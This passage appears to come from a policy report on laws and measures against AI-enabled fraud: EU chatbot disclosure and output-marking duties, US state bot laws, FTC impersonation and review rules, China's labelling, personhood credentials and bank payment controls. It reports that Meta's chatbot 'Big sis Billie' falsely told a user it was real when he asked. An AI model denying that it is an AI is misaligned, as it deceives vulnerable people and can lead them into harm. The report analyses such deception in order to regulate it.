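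The only general exception is when the system is obviously an AI. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) limit this to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is an invisible watermark or the word "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but companion chatbots and systems that elderly people are likely to use will probably need reminders. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about this.

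Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" would have failed this standard, because it told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real when he asked. His case happened in the United States, before the duty applied. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the law differently.

The disclosure duty does not apply when a person reviews a model's replies and sends them, or when software only translates. Both are large gaps where fraud is concerned, because most of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT in these ways.

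Article 50 covers AI systems but does not explicitly cover the models inside them. A company that supplies a model to other developers is encouraged, but not required, to make the model disclose that it is an AI. If a fraudster builds an agent on that model, the duty to disclose seems to fall on the fraudster. Publishing a model's weights does not trigger the duty, although a complete chatbot released as open source must comply.

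Some deception remains lawful. Police may use undisclosed systems to investigate crime where a law authorises it, and researchers may run Turing tests with systems they built only for research.

### Marking output in Europe

A second duty requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. For text, one way to do this is a watermark. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the European Union's AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the marking duty now covers old and new systems. The Omnibus did not delay the duty to inform people.

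The marking duty does not cover source code or routine editing. A separate duty requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it. They do not have to label text that has gone through proper human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling does not count as a review.

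A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek do not appear on the published list. They must still obey the law and will have to show in some other way that they comply. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, though the Commission expects to send signatories fewer requests for information.

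National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office enforces it when the same corporate group made both the system and its model, or when the system is part of a very large platform. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. No fine appears to have been announced, which is unsurprising after four months.

### American laws on undisclosed bots

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose a chatbot, but several states have passed their own laws. The table compares five of them.

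| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | Anyone using a bot to sell or to influence a vote | Intent to deceive about the bot's identity and the content of its message | Possible claims under unfair competition law |
| California, companions | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would think it was human | Injured users can sue |
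| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot in consumer trade | It may mislead a reasonable consumer | Counts as an unfair trade practice |
| Utah | Businesses using AI with consumers | A clear question from the consumer, or a high-risk service | State penalties |
| New York, companions | Operators of AI companions | The start of a conversation, with repeats in long ones | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is the hardest of these laws to break. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a bot's user breaks the law only if they intend to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. A mattress shop whose chatbot posed as a person named Anna could therefore argue that it didn't break the law because the chatbot told customers only the truth about the mattresses.

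The law also gives victims no direct right to sue, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* would have let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

Maine's law is easier to apply because it does not require intent. The *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit using a chatbot in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the business lied about its product or that anyone lost money.

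California's companion law excludes bots used only for customer service (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). Connecticut introduced rules for companion chatbots in October 2026, and Washington and Oregon will follow in January 2027 (Wiley Connect, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*).

In states without such a law, attorneys general may still treat an undisclosed bot as a deceptive practice. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls the merits of these claims questionable, though Cooley is a law firm that advises the companies that would face them. Public examples of enforcement under any state bot law are hard to find.

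DLA Piper (2026) found that nearly all of these laws seem to apply to one-to-one chats rather than advertisements. They would probably not cover a machine-written forum post praising a mattress either, unless it led to a conversation with a buyer.

### Federal rules on impersonation and reviews

Two rules from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cover some of what the state laws miss, and they apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The first, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business, or falsely claiming to be affiliated with one. It would cover the fake attorneys' website that used the name of the FBI's complaint centre. The adopted rule does not cover posing as a private individual, though the FTC proposed in 2024 to add this.

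Fraud was already illegal, but the rule makes it easier for the FTC to seek refunds and civil penalties in court. The FTC reported five cases under it in the first year, very few compared with the number of impersonation scams, many of which operate from abroad.

The second rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits fake reviews and testimonials. It covers businesses that write or sell them, and businesses that buy or publish them when they know or should know they are fake. A review breaks the rule if its supposed author does not exist or never used the product. The FTC can seek penalties only for knowing violations. In December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies.

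### China's labelling rules

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Providers must add a visible label and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and add a label to content that appears to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it.

In China, a provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a fraud. China's internet regulator has removed unlabelled content and penalised accounts in enforcement campaigns, but it is unknown how much unlabelled text remains. Text is harder to police than images because it loses its metadata when someone copies it into a chat.

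### What disclosure laws can do about fraud

The main weakness of all these duties is that fraudsters will ignore them. A fine for failing to label a chatbot will not deter someone prepared to steal a person's savings. If honest businesses all label their chatbots, people may even start to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a human.

Disclosure duties are more useful against companies that can be traced and have something to lose. An honest seller that discloses its chatbot may lose sales, as happened in Luo's experiment, and a rule that binds every seller stops competitors from gaining by staying silent. The rule also gives regulators a reason to act before anyone has proved a loss. In Wongbandue's case, the transcript clearly shows that the chatbot lied, even though it is hard to prove that the lie caused his journey.

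Lawmakers could deter some fraudsters by requiring providers of hosted models to make the models disclose that they are AI when asked. Automated agents on hosted models would then be riskier to run, since any victim could expose one by asking whether it is an AI. Fraudsters could still use downloaded models or workers who paste in replies.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

People could instead prove that they are human, which would shift attention from the machine to the account. A personhood credential is a digital token that would let them do this without revealing their identity. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a system with two stages, enrolment and use. On a dating site, one version could work like this:

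1. The applicant shows an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that they are a real person who has no credential yet.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the applicant joins the dating site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a certified secret but reveals nothing else about it.
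4. The phone also combines the secret with the site's name to produce a tag, and proves that it did so correctly. The same person always gets the same tag on that site, so the site can refuse a second account.

The tag is *H*(secret, site name), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Another site would receive a different tag, so the two sites could not use their tags to tell that they shared a member. The issuer knows who enrolled but not where they use the credential.

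Limiting each person to one account per site matters more than proving that the person is human. A scammer is human and could get a credential, but would then have one account on each site instead of thousands.

### Three hard cases for personhood credentials

A scammer could rent or steal other people's credentials. A site would accept them because the proof shows only that a valid credential exists, not who is holding the phone. A fingerprint check on the phone would make theft harder but would not prevent renting, since the owner would cooperate. Scam compounds could also use their workers' credentials. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 300 staff, whose credentials would be enough for about 300 accounts on every site.

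Renting would still cost money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities used to set up profiles often cost $70 to $100. If a credential costs $100 and a site bans it after 50 contacts, it adds $2 to the cost of each contact. A spammer who earns a cent per message could not afford that, but a romance scammer could. If only one contact in 1,000 lost $40,000, roughly the average loss in romance complaints to the FBI, the scammer would still take in an average of $40 per contact.

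A personhood credential proves that a person holds an account, but not that the person writes the messages. A real person who pastes in a model's replies would pass every check honestly, so these credentials would do little about the way scam compounds already use ChatGPT. They also don't show which person holds the account, so they would not expose someone posing as a victim's brother. A bank employee could add a second credential that proves where they work.

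The third case is a person without documents, such as a refugee who has lost their passport. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. A site that required a credential only governments issued would exclude many of them.

Issuers could accept other evidence. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes an existing system that uses the pattern of a person's iris, but some people will reasonably refuse to have their eyes scanned. Allowing several kinds of issuer would include more people but weaken the limit on accounts. If five issuers did not compare their records, one person could get a credential from each and open five accounts on each site.

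A site could make the credential optional and show a badge on verified profiles. People without documents could still join, but other members might distrust them and might trust a verified scammer more than they should.

### Delaying and refunding payments

Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. They can do this without knowing whether a human or a machine persuaded the customer to send the money. The delay gives the victim time to talk to someone else, but a scammer who has spent weeks building trust may have already coached the victim on how to answer the bank's questions.

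Singapore has gone further for victims who refuse to believe a warning. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict a likely victim's transactions for 30 days. The power might protect someone's savings, but it also lets the state override an adult's decision about their own money.

Britain also requires banks to refund most people who were tricked into paying a fraudster's British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The rule does not cover payments abroad or transfers to an account the victim controls, so it can leave a romance-baiting victim who first buys cryptocurrency in their own name without a refund.

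Refunds help victims, but their effect on total fraud is unclear. The industry body UK Finance reported that losses from this kind of payment fraud fell by 2% in 2024, to £451 million. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the refund rule, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8%. With no comparison group, these figures cannot show what would have happened without the rule.

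Australia had a larger fall, with scam losses down 26% in 2024 to about A$2 billion, according to its National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre opened in 2023 to coordinate banks, telephone companies and police. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 33% in 2024. The contrast suggests that coordinated controls can help, but Australia introduced several measures at once and the two countries count losses differently.

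### Checking advertisers

Platforms can also check who is paying for an advertisement. Such checks would have made "Date Bait" harder to run, because its scammers found their targets through paid advertisements. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to verify advertisers' identities. In December 2025, Reuters reported that, according to internal Meta documents, scam advertisements there had fallen sharply, but some of the advertisers had moved to other markets.

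Advertiser checks therefore seem to work where they are compulsory, but a country that acts alone may push some of the fraud elsewhere. The checks can also fail in the same way as personhood credentials, since a scammer can pay a real company to place the advertisements. The checks would not affect scams that begin with a "wrong number" text or a message on a dating site.
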